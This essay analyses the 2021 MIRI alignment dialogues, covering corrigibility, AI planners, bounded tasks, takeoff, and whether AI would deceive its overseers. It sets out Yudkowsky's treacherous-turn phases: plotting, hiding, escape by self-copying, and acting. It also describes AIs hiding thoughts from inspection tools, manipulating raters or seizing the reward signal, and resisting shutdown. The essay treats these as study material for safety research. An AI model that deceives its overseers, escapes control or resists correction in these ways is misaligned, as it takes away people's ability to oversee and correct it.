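Soares suspected that Ngo had missed part of this argument, so on 12 September he wrote out his own version. He argued that if someone asked GPT-3 for a plan to save the world, the result would be full of impossible actions and actions that defeat each other. In a plan that works, the actions reinforce each other, which he compared to photons in a laser. The plan must also include ways of staying on target, as if the beam could refocus in fog and change course when it met a mirror. But if the developers notice a mistake and try to shut the AI down or change its goal, they become obstacles to the plan too. They therefore need a plan that overcomes nearly every obstacle but gives way to these two.

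Yudkowsky replied "GOOD ANALOGY" to the laser comparison. He uses "corrigibility" for the properties that would keep an AI from fighting its makers if they had built it slightly wrong, such as letting them switch it off. The analogy suggests that corrigibility conflicts with powerful planning, and isn't just an extra feature that someone has to remember to add.

MIRI's researchers once set out to show that the conflict was only superficial, and Soares told Shah that they had failed. Some of their designs gave the AI a reason to talk people into shutting it down. Others led it to bet at absurd odds that nobody would shut it down. Yudkowsky described a roomful of people at a workshop spending days on ever more complicated proposals, none of which worked. This is evidence that the problem is hard, but it comes from a few groups working with one mathematical framework, in which an AI maximises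 expected utility. Yudkowsky expected people to respond by proposing AIs that don't fit the framework. He compared them to inventors who are talked out of one perpetual motion machine and then design a more complicated one.

Soares guessed that Ngo could follow all this and still disagree with the next claim, that only a laser can save the world. Soares himself thought AI built from shallow patterns would neither destroy the world nor save it, and he put almost none of his effort into aligning it. He expected a later "phase shift", when AI begins to make deep, laser-like plans, and thought the real difficulties lay there. He admitted that GPT had surprised him and that the shallow kind of AI might surprise him again.

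### Ngo's AI that understands more than it wants

Ngo thought people might build AI that understands the world much better than we do but is much less driven to act in it. He suggested that humans want power because our ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment, in groups that rewarded those who gained power over others. He thought humans had also become more agentic because so little knowledge fits into the genome that each person has to relearn almost everything their parents knew. Training a neural network on mathematics or science involves much less of these pressures. He inferred that an Einstein-level scientist should be much easier to build than an Einstein-level conqueror, because evolution did very little to optimise human brains for science.

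He also cited GPT-3, which could do a range of reasoning tasks while barely pursuing any goals. He said he would have been significantly less optimistic if researchers had needed to train language models to act in complex simulated worlds before the models could reason.

Yudkowsky accepted most of the contrasts between humans and neural networks. But he thought GPT-3 was a poor guide to AGI, because it relied on a vast store of memorised shallow patterns and he doubted that AGI would. The two men came closest to agreeing about mathematics. Yudkowsky found it plausible that someone could build a superhuman theorem-prover with no wider aims. He said that if proving some theorem would save the world, he would drop everything else and work on that.

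He thought science was much more dangerous, for reasons he and Ngo worked out together. People have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a proof. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world and often has to design experiments, which means searching for actions with particular consequences. Ngo replied that an AI could have a little of this ability without having a lot. It might run experiments well for a few days and then become incoherent, as GPT-3 did in long texts, because nobody had trained it to keep going for longer. Yudkowsky recalled that a language model called Transformer-XL had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) but could handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by this tenfold increase, but a hundredfold increase would have surprised him a little, though it wouldn't have surprised Yudkowsky.

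Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI could become useful enough to help with alignment before it became dangerous. Ngo was willing to suppose that AI would want to take over the world at some level of intelligence, but he thought that level was probably well above ours, which would leave time to get help from weaker systems. He pointed out to Shah that humans also have general intelligence, and that it alone doesn't enable us to destroy the world. Yudkowsky thought an AI with the intelligence of a village idiot, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably be safe. But he was already worried about one at Einstein's level, and he thought a pivotal act would require an even more capable system.

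One part of Ngo's case has held up well since. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that training an AI purely to predict should produce a predictor and not an agent, and that this has stayed true as models have grown substantially. It puts the danger of getting an agent instead at 1–5%, down from an earlier 5–10%. But Ngo didn't expect developers to stop at prediction, and he saw most of the danger in what they would do next.

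### Bounded tasks, and help from governments

Ngo had spent most of the debate questioning Yudkowsky, so on 25 September he circulated a document about his own beliefs. In the text Bensinger and colleagues posted, he expected developers to train AGI partly by having it predict text, code and video. They would also use reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns to do more of whatever earns it a reward. They might reward it for doing well on bounded tasks, probably using human ratings, or for achieving long-term goals in rich, open-ended environments.

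Most of Ngo's probability of catastrophe came from AGIs trained mainly on long-term goals. He thought such training was a long way off because feedback on a long-term goal arrives slowly in the real world, and he expected realistic artificial environments to be hard to build. By the time developers could train AGIs this way, he thought, AI trained on bounded tasks would have changed the situation considerably.

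Yudkowsky said he could accept a version of this, but that all its safety came from the tasks being bounded. He gave little weight to the human ratings. He also didn't think artificial environments would delay anyone for long, because setting a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it.

Ngo also compared an AI trained only to answer questions with a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees are reasonably intelligent, but they find science very hard because nothing trained them to apply their intelligence to it. He thought the AI would likewise find it hard to apply its intelligence to influencing the world. Barnes didn't find this intuitive, because predicting the world and influencing it might well have much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees has with doing science. This supports Yudkowsky's comparison with cars, although Barnes told Ngo that defending Yudkowsky wasn't the aim.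 Yudkowsky asked which restricted set of questions could save the world without producing something dangerous inside the AI. He thought that any task small enough to be safe was too small to matter, while Ngo thought that bounded work could add up to a great deal.

The document also ranked measures that governments might take by how much competent effort each would need. Ngo guessed that the United States and China could stop any other country from leading in AI with about as much effort as it took to ban chemical and biological weapons. Yudkowsky thought it would take closer to the effort of the First World War, including military threats against former allies. Shulman agreed that an AI ban would be much harder than the ban on chemical weapons, which had little military use, and added that the Soviet Union had built an enormous biological weapons programme after signing a ban on such weapons.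 But he pointed out that the most advanced chips come from a single supply chain that depends on one Dutch maker of lithography machines, ASML. Yudkowsky had been assuming that controlling AI chips would take the effort of the Second World War, but he now thought the effort of the First might be enough.

Ngo moved further. In a closing comment of 12 November, he said the debate had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of the arguments about coordination. He expected governments to put about as much competent effort into AI risk as they had put into fighting COVID, and concluded that this was too little to justify his initial optimism. Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism, which had taken up most of their time, convinced Ngo less than he had expected, so his view of how AI thinks changed relatively little even though his overall estimate of the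 danger rose.

### Could an AI do deep science by shallow thinking?

In their conversation of 4 October, Ngo and Yudkowsky looked for something they could test. Ngo suspected that GPT-3 might already talk about abstract science more cogently than a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. He proposed giving such a person an economics textbook for a month and then quizzing both. Yudkowsky said the comparison was unfair, since GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook. He said the person should instead read a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation and practise writing their own.

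Yudkowsky then allowed that a later GPT might hold its own in a debate with an economics professor, by reusing points from the internet, and still have no ability to do science. He didn't think a well-reviewed paper would prove much either, because he didn't trust the reviewers. Ngo rightly said this made it harder to find tests on which they disagreed. If neither winning arguments nor publishing papers counts, Yudkowsky's view is hard to check until an AI does something really new. He was pretty sure, though, that GPT-4 wouldn't write reasonable and correct science papers, and he largely doubted that a GPT-5 with the same design and more layers would.

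Nanotechnology was a better example for him. To invent it, he said, an AI would have to throw away old assumptions, find new ways to represent the problem, and work out which questions to ask, all in fields where trial runs are too expensive to do billions of them for training. He saw no reason why an AI that could do all that wouldn't notice that the world contains humans, or that it exists itself. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, does only a small part of the job because it can't invent concepts.

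Ngo found this "fairly persuasive" but still expected people to find clever ways of combining narrow systems to do more and more of the work. Yudkowsky couldn't absolutely rule out a scientist succeeding by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but it would astonish him.

Ngo and Yudkowsky ended up disagreeing about how discovery works. Ngo described one model in which scientists deliberately pursue and test hypotheses, and another in which progress depends on flashes of insight that come from something more like pattern-matching. Yudkowsky said the first was true and the second false, because insights come to people who have been looking in the right places. Ngo thought the first was probably truer of humans, but wondered whether that was only because evolution had hardly optimised us for science. He suggested that an AI optimised for science from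 the start might rely more on trained intuition, as athletes do.

### Would good behaviour generalise as far as ability?

Shah conceded more than Ngo had. In his logged emails and chats with Yudkowsky from November 2021, he agreed that high-impact plans need consequentialist reasoning, that people will build AI that produces such plans, and that this is scary. He was still more optimistic than Yudkowsky, in part because he thought many partial measures raise the level of intelligence at which a misaligned AI becomes fatal, and might raise it enough for a pivotal act. He also expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest projects. His main reason was that consequentialist reasoning is dangerous only when it serves a bad goal, and he saw a real chance that the AI would end up with a good enough goal without much special effort.

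Yudkowsky asked Shah for concrete examples of the partial measures. Shah imagined AI assistants that label the parts of a neural network in terms people understand, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs on which another AI would misbehave. Yudkowsky said he could think of endless ideas like this, and that if he could test sixty, the usual 5% would leave him with three that worked. He thought better labels would give people stronger evidence that their AI was planning to kill them, but no way to make it stop. Shah thought developers could retrain the AI on the bad inputs. He concluded that their real disagreement was about how hard it is to align a neural network in the first place.

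He then described a training scheme in which an AI replies to tweets, emails and messages, and users rate the replies. At this stage the AI is too weak to do any damage or to fool the users. Later, when it is much stronger, it has to do something like design nanomachines, a task on which it has never been rated. Yudkowsky expected "the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail". Shah wasn't confident of either success or failure, and he used the car example to question Yudkowsky's confidence. If Shah claimed that a robot trained only on blue cars was sure to be bad at driving red ones, Yudkowsky would rightly reject the claim. Shah argued that Yudkowsky likewise shouldn't be so sure that good behaviour learned from emails won't carry over.

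Soares gave the most direct answer, arguing that all training reinforces ways of thinking that help in many fields, because they are implicit in every problem an AI faces and have a simple mathematical form. He contrasted these with the values people want the AI to pursue, which are not implicit in the problems and have no simple boundary. Shah replied that a lot of human values are implicit in the text of the internet, which AI learns to predict, and that training on human ratings isn't very far removed from those values. This disagreement is more tractable than most in the logs, since researchers can study what an AI learns from text and ratings.

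Shah also brought up a design called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The AI doesn't know what it should maximise, so it treats human behaviour as evidence:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

While the AI is unsure of its goal, it asks useful questions and avoids irreversible actions, and this behaviour is coherent. Yudkowsky objected to P(behaviour | goal), the assumption about how people with a given goal behave, which nobody knows how to write down correctly. If the assumption is wrong, the AI can become more and more certain of the wrong goal, and it will stop accepting corrections once it thinks it has nothing left to learn. Ngo sided with Yudkowsky in this exchange, although he was closer to Shah on the overall danger. In the end they all agreed that an AI can coherently learn what to aim for. Soares said the hard part was aiming a powerful optimiser at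 anything in particular.

Shah was most puzzled by Yudkowsky's confidence. He could usually agree that a guarantee of safety would require solving each problem Yudkowsky raised, but not that we would almost certainly die if one remained unsolved. Yudkowsky replied by comparing alignment to building a rocket. The forces in a rocket are so large compared with the strength of its materials that it will explode unless engineers constrain every part of it, though people imagine that something unusual has to go wrong. He argued that surprises in such work are mostly unpleasant, so a well-calibrated forecast will look absurdly gloomy.

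Shah wondered whether the crux was Yudkowsky's point that people have to succeed on the first try. Shah agreed that the first failure with a superintelligence nobody can control would be the last, but he mostly didn't agree that work on weaker AI reveals almost nothing about a superintelligence. Yudkowsky said early failures do teach something. The Dartmouth researchers who hoped to produce strong AI in one summer in the 1950s learned that it was harder than they had thought, but not how to build it.

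On 14 November Shah complained that part of the argument was circular. When he asked why an AI would have a bad goal, he kept hearing what a capable AI with a bad goal would do. Yudkowsky had run out of energy by then, but he gave two answers the following February. One was that humans are already an example. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but their descendants build Moon rockets and don't care much about passing on genes. Our abilities carried over to new circumstances much better than our usefulness to our genes did.

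The other was that the people giving the ratings misjudge gains and losses in predictable ways and can be deceived. An AI that learned exactly what produces high ratings would learn these errors as part of its goal, and could score highest by manipulating the raters or seizing control of the signal. So the AI would be fatal even if training worked perfectly.

The argument from evolution is the weaker of the two. It rests on a single case, and Ngo had told Yudkowsky in September that our ancestors couldn't have understood the concept of genetic fitness, so it's no surprise that evolution didn't make them pursue it. Shah similarly thought that an AGI would already have our concepts from its early training, and that later training might connect them to its goals. The argument about ratings is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on training going wrong. Shah had suggested that people could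 rate an AI with the help of other AIs, so that the supervisor was always smarter than the AI it supervised. He also doubted that AGI must be coherent in a way that would stop corrigibility from working. He thought an AI might learn what its raters wanted closely enough for the errors not to matter, but Yudkowsky thought those errors would be fatal. The log ends soon after the February answers and doesn't include Shah's reply to them.

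### What Christiano thought

Christiano spent his conversations with Yudkowsky on takeoff, so the logs show his view of alignment mostly through what others said about it. The proposal they mention most often is iterated amplification. A person uses copies of an AI to help with questions that are too hard to answer alone. Developers then train a new AI to give the same answers directly, a step called distillation, and repeat the process with the new AI. Ngo thought this could make training on bounded tasks more powerful, and so reduce the chance of catastrophe from open-ended training, but that it didn't directly address the hardest case. Yudkowsky doubted that the technique would exist before the world ended, and told Shah that if it did, he would expect it to fail at distillation. He also complained that he couldn't get Christiano to describe such schemes as concretely as Shah had.

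Christiano had also written about corrigibility, and Shah associated him with the idea of a "broad basin", in which a roughly corrigible AI will help people find and fix its remaining faults, so developers don't need to get it exactly right at the start. Soares described a related hope, which he attributed to people who think like Christiano, that an AI might try to do what a person would want at every step of its thinking, with no overall goal to protect. Soares didn't rule out that someone with enough mastery of minds could build such an AI, but he expected ordinary training to favour thinking organised around a goal.

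These proposals suggest that Christiano thought developers might align AI with methods fairly close to existing ones. We can't infer how likely he thought they were to work, either from the proposals or from his confidence that takeoff would be continuous. Judging from the logs, he and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an only approximately corrigible AI would become more or less corrigible as it grew more capable.

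## What did the participants expect about AI systems deceiving people?

Deception came up in Ngo's questions about how an AI makes plans, in Tallinn's written comments, and when Shah asked why an AI would have bad goals, though nobody had set out to debate it. Tallinn did ask for it to become a topic of the main debate. In the log by Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky replied that this would only work if Ngo disagreed with him about it. Tallinn hoped Ngo would disagree about something, but they didn't take the request any further.

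A person who worries about deceptive AI may be claiming that a capable AI could deceive its overseers, that it will do so by default (unless developers find a way to prevent it), or that the overseers won't find out until it's too late to stop it. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a clumsy AI might often try to deceive people and get caught every time.

Yudkowsky insisted on a similar separation when discussing takeoff with Tallinn, who had written that AI might fall into a "pit of generality", either by improving itself or because somebody turned up the settings of an experiment. Yudkowsky was sure that a smart enough AI could reach superintelligence, but thought it merely possible that AI would first improve a lot from extra training or hardware alone. The two might happen at nearly the same time and still be different events. Tallinn agreed to call the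 stages the slide, the edge and the fall. Although this exchange was about takeoff, claims about deception need to be separated with the same care.

### An AI that only writes plans

On 8 September, Ngo described a hypothetical AI planner. People give it a goal and an imaginary situation, and it writes a plan that would achieve the goal in that situation. He thought this AI would reason about how to achieve goals without trying to achieve any itself. He contrasted it with an AI that chooses what to tell people to get what it wants.

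In his log with Ngo, Yudkowsky agreed that the idea made sense and such a planner might be noticeably safer, though still dangerous. But he doubted that ordinary training would produce one, since an AI trained on imaginary situations might come to care about real ones too. A plan that would kill or corrupt its readers in an imaginary situation might also do so in the real one. And someone could describe the real world to the planner as its next imaginary situation.

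Shah at first took Yudkowsky to mean that any plan for building nanomachines is dangerous no matter who writes it, which seemed obviously false to Shah if the author meant well. By 8 November Shah understood the point to be that a misaligned superintelligence would pick a plan that convinced its readers and killed them anyway, so letting them read it first would add no safety. Shah still saw some value in less intelligent planners, because a fatal plan would have to be too complicated for the people carrying it out to see where it led.

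Ngo then imagined a plan in which one part cooperates with the person who carries it out and another part works against them. He granted that the parts aren't different in kind and can't be separated, but thought one might be much larger than the other. If the AI could give only a short outline, for example, it might have less room to manipulate anyone. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion and keeping only the good parts. He said the AI wouldn't divide its thinking into parts we consider good and bad. He also thought the danger came from how hard the AI had to think to come up with the plan. He said he could easily write a program that safely printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!", but it wouldn't help anyone.

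Ngo replied by asking whether training could get an AI to spend 99% of its time on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. He had in mind an AI whose plans and research were beyond human ability, but not one at the limit of intelligence. Yudkowsky had remarked earlier that the AI draws no line between the two activities. Ngo accepted that the AI itself might not recognise these categories, but this didn't settle his question, because he meant a rough split that appears after training, much as evolution left humans with a split between moving around and thinking.

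Yudkowsky then said that an AI designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. To be safe, he said, it would have to spend so little time on this that it never completed the thought that a particular action would kill them.

Yudkowsky was right that it is little comfort if an AI spends only a small percentage of its time thinking about its operators. If it does the equivalent of a century of human engineering, 1% of that is a year. But he answered Ngo's question about manipulating people by talking about killing them. An AI that spends 1% of its time wording its plans persuasively may be a problem without being lethal.

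Neither man could say what would determine the percentage. Ngo suggested comparing the extra reward an AI would get from modelling humans with what it would get from becoming a better engineer. If engineering earned more reward, training would presumably improve mostly engineering skill. Yudkowsky replied, as he later did to Christiano's essay, that human brains gained abilities that evolution had not selected for. In his account, our ancestors also had to model other minds to outwit rivals, and they could then use the same ability on themselves. Ngo thought this happened only because each human has to learn so much afresh. They soon moved on.

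Ngo later summarised Yudkowsky as believing that no training regime would produce the 99%/1% split. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he meant only the regimes that people would by default find first, in the short time before somebody else destroyed the world.

### The treacherous turn

An AI makes a treacherous turn if it cooperates while it is weak and defects once it can do so safely. Bostrom uses the term in *Superintelligence*. On 19 September, Tallinn asked Yudkowsky what this would look like in a real training run, and Yudkowsky described several phases:

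1. Overt plotting: the AI has worked out that taking over would serve its goals, but not that it should hide this.
2. Hiding and biding: it understands its operators well enough to expect better results if it behaves for now.
3. Escape: it decides that waiting is riskier than acting, and perhaps copies itself to the internet.
4. Doomed: it could act at once with a better than 90% chance of winning, but waits to improve its chances.
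5. Terminal: further waiting would cost it more than it gains, so it acts.

Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that an AI would think of taking over before it thought of hiding the idea, perhaps long before. He therefore expected people to get a warning, but thought they would probably waste it, either by explaining the AI's plots away or by training the AI in a way that only hid them.

Yudkowsky also explained why careful developers might fool themselves. They might train an AI not to plot in simple settings, then test it in harder ones where they can still see any plots. He expected the plots to return. The developers would then keep trying methods until one passed the test, but that method might fail in the still harder setting where failure kills everyone. Passing the test becomes weaker evidence as they try more methods. If each method has a 5% chance of hiding the plots from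 the test without changing the AI's goals, the chance that at least one of twenty independent methods will do so is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Tallinn had suggested that doom might come in slow motion, because an AI would care more about making sure it won than about winning quickly. Yudkowsky agreed about the AI's priorities but thought people wouldn't notice any slow motion. The AI's overseers would see nothing wrong while it raised its chance of success from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9999%. The gains shrink with each improvement, since going from 90% to 99% removes nine percentage points of risk but going from 99.99% to 99.999% removes only 0.009. Distant galaxies pass out of reach while the AI waits, so eventually it does better by acting.

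Yudkowsky was more certain how events would end than in what order they would happen. He thought an AI might try to escape early if it expected its developers to erase it, but he warned against counting on a young AI to spread across the internet as AIs do in films. If its operators gave it enough computing power and access to a laboratory, it might never need to copy itself. He thought that if his scenarios were badly wrong, it would probably be because things started happening earlier and more chaotically.

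He said he could have worked all of this out in 2005 or 2010, because it required no knowledge of modern AI. The argument is that an AI whose goals conflict with its operators' goals will usually do better if it hides its own. This is a good reason to expect an AI to hide its goals once it has such goals and understands its situation, but a much weaker reason to expect that training will produce an AI like that.

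### How an AI might learn to hide

Tallinn accepted that once an AI was hiding and biding its time, Yudkowsky's prediction had basically come true. He could easily see how an AI would come to plot openly, since a plot comes from the same kind of search that developers train AI to do. He had more trouble seeing how it would go from plotting to hiding, because it would have to take account of itself and the people watching it.

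Tallinn pressed the point because he expected AI researchers to dismiss Yudkowsky's phases as anthropomorphism. He had once won over a well-known researcher by presenting AI control as an exhaustive search through a simple grid world with an off button. This let him make the argument without asking the researcher to imagine being an AI. He wanted a similar account of hiding.

Yudkowsky described five levels of AI capability. At the first, an AI only repeats what worked before. At the second, it can imagine new ways to reach its goal, and at the third, it plans over longer periods. At the fourth, it works out how people will react to its actions and hides the ones that would alarm them. At the fifth, it also hides its thoughts from tools that people use to read them.

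Tallinn translated the first four steps into types of program. The first was a system that learns which actions earn rewards without modelling the world. The second was a search through possible futures, and the third was a deeper search with a memory of earlier rounds. Tallinn thought this third type could reach the fourth step if its model of the world also included people in enough detail. He could imagine the fifth step only in the abstract and didn't know how to program an example. Yudkowsky agreed that the fifth step was much harder to specify. He placed MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of the games it plays, on the second step.

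Yudkowsky didn't think the fifth step was necessary for disaster. If developers train away every bad thought they can detect, the undetectable ones may remain, even if the AI never tried to hide anything. He also thought the tools of 2021 revealed so little that an AI would hardly need to hide its thoughts.

Yudkowsky expected an AI to start hiding its intentions sooner if developers trained it to predict human text, because much of that text comes from people thinking about what other people think. An AI that learns Go by playing against itself gets much less practice at modeling other minds. Developers might therefore try to build an AI that was brilliant at engineering but very bad at predicting how others would react to it. Yudkowsky thought that if they did nothing else, the result would be an AI that openly plotted to kill them.

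Ngo had raised a related doubt on 5 September, in a discussion with Yudkowsky about AI scientists. He thought a system might solve scientific problems without knowing that it was an AI or that people were training it. He had a "fairly strong" expectation that AI wouldn't develop a model of itself by chance unless training pushed it to. An AI that doesn't know it is in training can't choose to behave well only until training ends. This is Ngo's clearest reason for doubting that AI will hide its goals by default, though he wasn't talking about deception at the time. Yudkowsky replied that even if science doesn't require a model of oneself, an AI that can do science may be close enough to having one that it develops one by accident, especially if such a model is slightly useful.

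In November, Yudkowsky gave Shah an example in which an AI trained to predict text starts with dozens of small drives that happen to produce good predictions. As it becomes more capable, these combine into a larger goal that it could best pursue by transforming the world. It then keeps making good predictions for as long as it expects people to check them, so people can't tell from the predictions that its reason for making them has changed.

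### What overseers could find out

A simpler kind of deception is the approval-seeking Ngo mentioned on 5 September. Three days later he guessed that this was why Yudkowsky objected to AI that only writes plans, but Yudkowsky said that such an AI wouldn't be safe even if it didn't seek approval.

In the log of his conversation with Yudkowsky, Shah came closest to discussing deception on 13 November, when he made a comparison to plagiarism. A student can get away with copying an essay even if the teacher is smarter, because only the student knows where the essay came from. Similarly, an AI knows more about its own thinking than its supervisors do, so training may reward it for things that only it knows are bad. Shah thought this incentive was likely to be real but that future research could probably solve the problem.

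He suggested debate as one method. Two copies of an AI answer a question and argue about their answers, and a human decides who wins. The questions start with topics like mathematical proofs and eventually include what to do next to carry out a pivotal act. Ideally, each copy could also inspect the other's thoughts and report on them credibly. Shah worried that the copies might realise they were playing against themselves and refuse to compete.

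Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the AIs did compete, for example over whether to mix some unfamiliar proteins, and each said that the other's plan was murderous. Shah answered that if training had generalised perfectly, a large tree of arguments would justify the right plan in terms humans could understand. Yudkowsky didn't believe developers would ever get an AI that far by this route. The problem of how a judge could choose between the AIs therefore remained unsolved, although debate might still help with questions that are easier to check.

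Soares had given Shah another reason why good behaviour is hard to interpret. He said a weak AI might accept a correction because it is corrigible, because it is pursuing good ends in its own way, or because it has some other goal and would rather comply than risk a shutdown. Shah agreed and added that the AI might be following a habit in that part of its behaviour.

Shah also said it was "straightforwardly true" that misaligned superintelligences would find ways to manipulate people. He mostly rejected the view that weaker AI reveals almost nothing about a superintelligence, but he mentioned the treacherous turn as one argument for it. On 14 November he listed the treacherous turn again, as an argument for expecting misaligned goals, and said he understood the arguments he was listing but wasn't saying he agreed with them.

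Yudkowsky and Shah had earlier discussed a case in which people notice the deception. Yudkowsky imagined a successor to MuZero that had learned from video games, internet text and robots. While researchers were arguing about whether to let it trade stocks, it began visibly trying to manipulate people, because it had learned that they affected its results. Shah thought something like this would happen eventually, though perhaps not so quickly, and that it could end in catastrophe if the programmers ignored the warning. Even if they took it seriously, Yudkowsky expected them to have no real fix while others caught up. His pessimism therefore doesn't depend on the AI hiding its deception until the end.

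### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano and Cotra mostly talked to Yudkowsky about takeoff, but in December 2021 they published a report with Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center about a problem closely related to deception. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People can't follow its complicated plans, so they judge each plan by what the AI predicts the security camera will show. A thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and take the real one. The video would look fine, even though the AI might know the diamond was gone.

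The report asks how people could train the AI to tell them what it knows. They might add a part that answers questions, and reward it for correct answers in cases they can check. That part might learn to answer according to what the AI knows, or it might learn to give the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Both ways of answering would earn full reward in training and differ only when the person was wrong. The report considers many ways of favouring the honest answer and finds a possible counterexample to each. The problem can arise even if the AI has no secret plan.

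Two people who expected fairly gradual progress evidently took hidden misbehaviour seriously enough to do a lot of work on it. But they set out to find a method that would work in the worst case, so the report doesn't show how likely they thought that case was. They may also have chosen the problem partly because they thought they could make progress on it.

### Who accepted which claim

| | AI could deceive people | It will by default | They won't find out in time |
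|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes, with the methods people find first | Likely, but probably after an early warning |
| Tallinn | Yes | Found a route to hidden actions plausible | Yes, once the AI starts hiding |
| Soares | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Shah | Yes, if misaligned | Not convinced that AI will be misaligned | Expected weaker AI to reveal more than Yudkowsky did |
| Ngo | Yes | Doubtful | Unclear |
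| Christiano and Cotra | Yes | Unclear | Took the possibility seriously |

Shulman, Karnofsky and Barnes said too little in these exchanges to show what they expected about deception. Among the others, Ngo's view is the hardest to determine. He took manipulation seriously enough to ask how much of it training would produce, but he raised his doubts about default behaviour while discussing science and planning, and he didn't respond to the phases Yudkowsky described in the exchange with Tallinn.

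## Did each participant's answers go together?

Only Yudkowsky, Ngo, Shah and Christiano gave something like an answer to all three questions. Two of Christiano's answers come from outside the logs, in AI Impacts' August 2019 interview, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He guessed there that failing to align AI would make the future about 10% worse in expectation, and admitted he had more or less made the number up.

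The table gives a source after each answer. Bensinger and colleagues posted the opening debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, and the source labeled "Ngo" is Ngo's write-up of his own views. "Not stated" means the person gave no clear answer in the exchanges discussed so far, though they may have given one elsewhere.

| | Will AI's abilities jump? | Is alignment very hard? | Will AI deceive people by default? |
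|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes, near the end: Yudkowsky and Christiano | Yes: Bensinger and colleagues | Yes, with the methods people find first: Shah and Yudkowsky |
| Soares | Probably: Shah and Yudkowsky | Yes: Shah and Yudkowsky | Not stated |
| Bensinger | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ngo | Expected a slower takeoff than Yudkowsky did: Ngo | Uncertain, perhaps on the easier side: Bensinger and colleagues | Doubtful: Bensinger and colleagues |
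| Shah | No: Shah and Yudkowsky | Uncertain: Shah and Yudkowsky | Not convinced: Shah and Yudkowsky |
| Christiano | Unlikely: Yudkowsky and Christiano | Probably a real problem, but far from hopeless: AI Impacts | Would wait and see: AI Impacts |
| Cotra | Probably not: September logs with Christiano and Yudkowsky | Not stated | Not stated |
| Shulman | No: September log with Yudkowsky | Not stated | Not stated |
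| Tallinn | Not stated | Not stated | Found it plausible: written comments of 18–20 September |
| Karnofsky | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Barnes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### Placings that another reader might dispute

The evidence for Soares's answer on takeoff is the weakest. On 7 November, Shah tried to list the difficulties that MIRI would say remain even if developers know what goal they want an AI to have. His list included having very little time to understand the situation, "because of fast / discontinuous takeoff". Soares gave the list a thumbs-up and called it "passable". He may have approved of the list as a whole without agreeing with every item.

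Yudkowsky's "yes" also needs some qualifying. He commented on Ngo's write-up that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. So he allowed for very impressive AI before the jump. Someone who cares mostly about mathematics might not call his forecast sudden.

Whether Christiano thought alignment was hard depends on whom we compare him with. He said his 10% was lower than anyone at MIRI would give and higher than almost anyone else would. He put the odds that there is a non-trivial problem at about two to one, and gave researchers at least a one-in-three chance of solving it on paper in advance. He was also answering a narrower question than MIRI, since he counted only cases in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and get one that isn't even trying to. According to him, MIRI called an AI aligned if running it produces good outcomes,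 which is a much stricter standard. Some of the gap between his estimate and theirs may come from this difference in definition. He also warned his interviewers that he would give different numbers if they asked again.

Shah's answer on takeoff is fairly clear. In an email of 6 November, he expected AI's rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow until they produced the kind of plans Yudkowsky worries about, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. His "uncertain" on alignment is harder to classify. A week later, he said he would be very pessimistic if superintelligence was coming soon, it would pursue a bad goal by default, and nobody had a realistic way to prevent this. He didn't believe the last two premises, but he wasn't confident they were false either.

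If we reduce these answers to yes or no and count every doubt as a no, Yudkowsky says yes three times, and Ngo, Shah and Christiano each say no three times. Much of this apparent split into two camps comes from counting doubts as noes. Someone who doesn't know whether alignment will be very hard is not an optimist in the ordinary sense. Shah's Alignment Newsletter put both "optimists" and "pessimists" in quotation marks, which seems appropriate.

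### People who fit neither camp

Christiano expected gradual progress and still thought AI was dangerous. A reader of his debate with Yudkowsky questioned whether we could learn much about AI risk from economic trends. If a particle collider might destroy the planet, the reader wrote, it would be strange to argue that it must be safe because it costs too small a share of world output. Christiano replied that he was predicting fairly continuous growth in what AI systems can do, "not that AI isn't risky or even that risk will emerge gradually". His prediction therefore left open the possibility that steadily improving systems could cause harm suddenly.

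Ngo is a complicated case because he criticised part of Christiano's argument for gradual takeoff before defending a version of it. His earlier post, *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, is about Christiano's reply to the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The reply depends on two claims. The first is that evolution missed some simple change that would have made chimpanzees much better at building on each other's knowledge. The second is that AI developers won't miss anything comparable, because they will keep pursuing every simple change that makes AI much more useful. Ngo gave the first claim 50% and the second 30%, so if the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%. This shows how little weight he put on this argument, not how likely he thought a gradual takeoff was, since one could happen for other reasons.

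Ngo doubted that developers would notice everything, partly because AI researchers had largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book criticizing an early kind. He also thought that a good idea might now bring a bigger jump the later it came, because more computing power would be available.

Ngo also argued that developers may find it as hard to tell a training process exactly which abilities they want an AI to have as it is to tell it which goals they want. Training could therefore produce abilities that nobody was aiming for, as evolution did. He called this "capabilities misspecification" and expected it to get worse for roughly the same reasons as alignment problems. Someone who accepts this argument has a reason to expect both sudden jumps and alignment problems, so they could hold both views without believing that either one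 causes the other.

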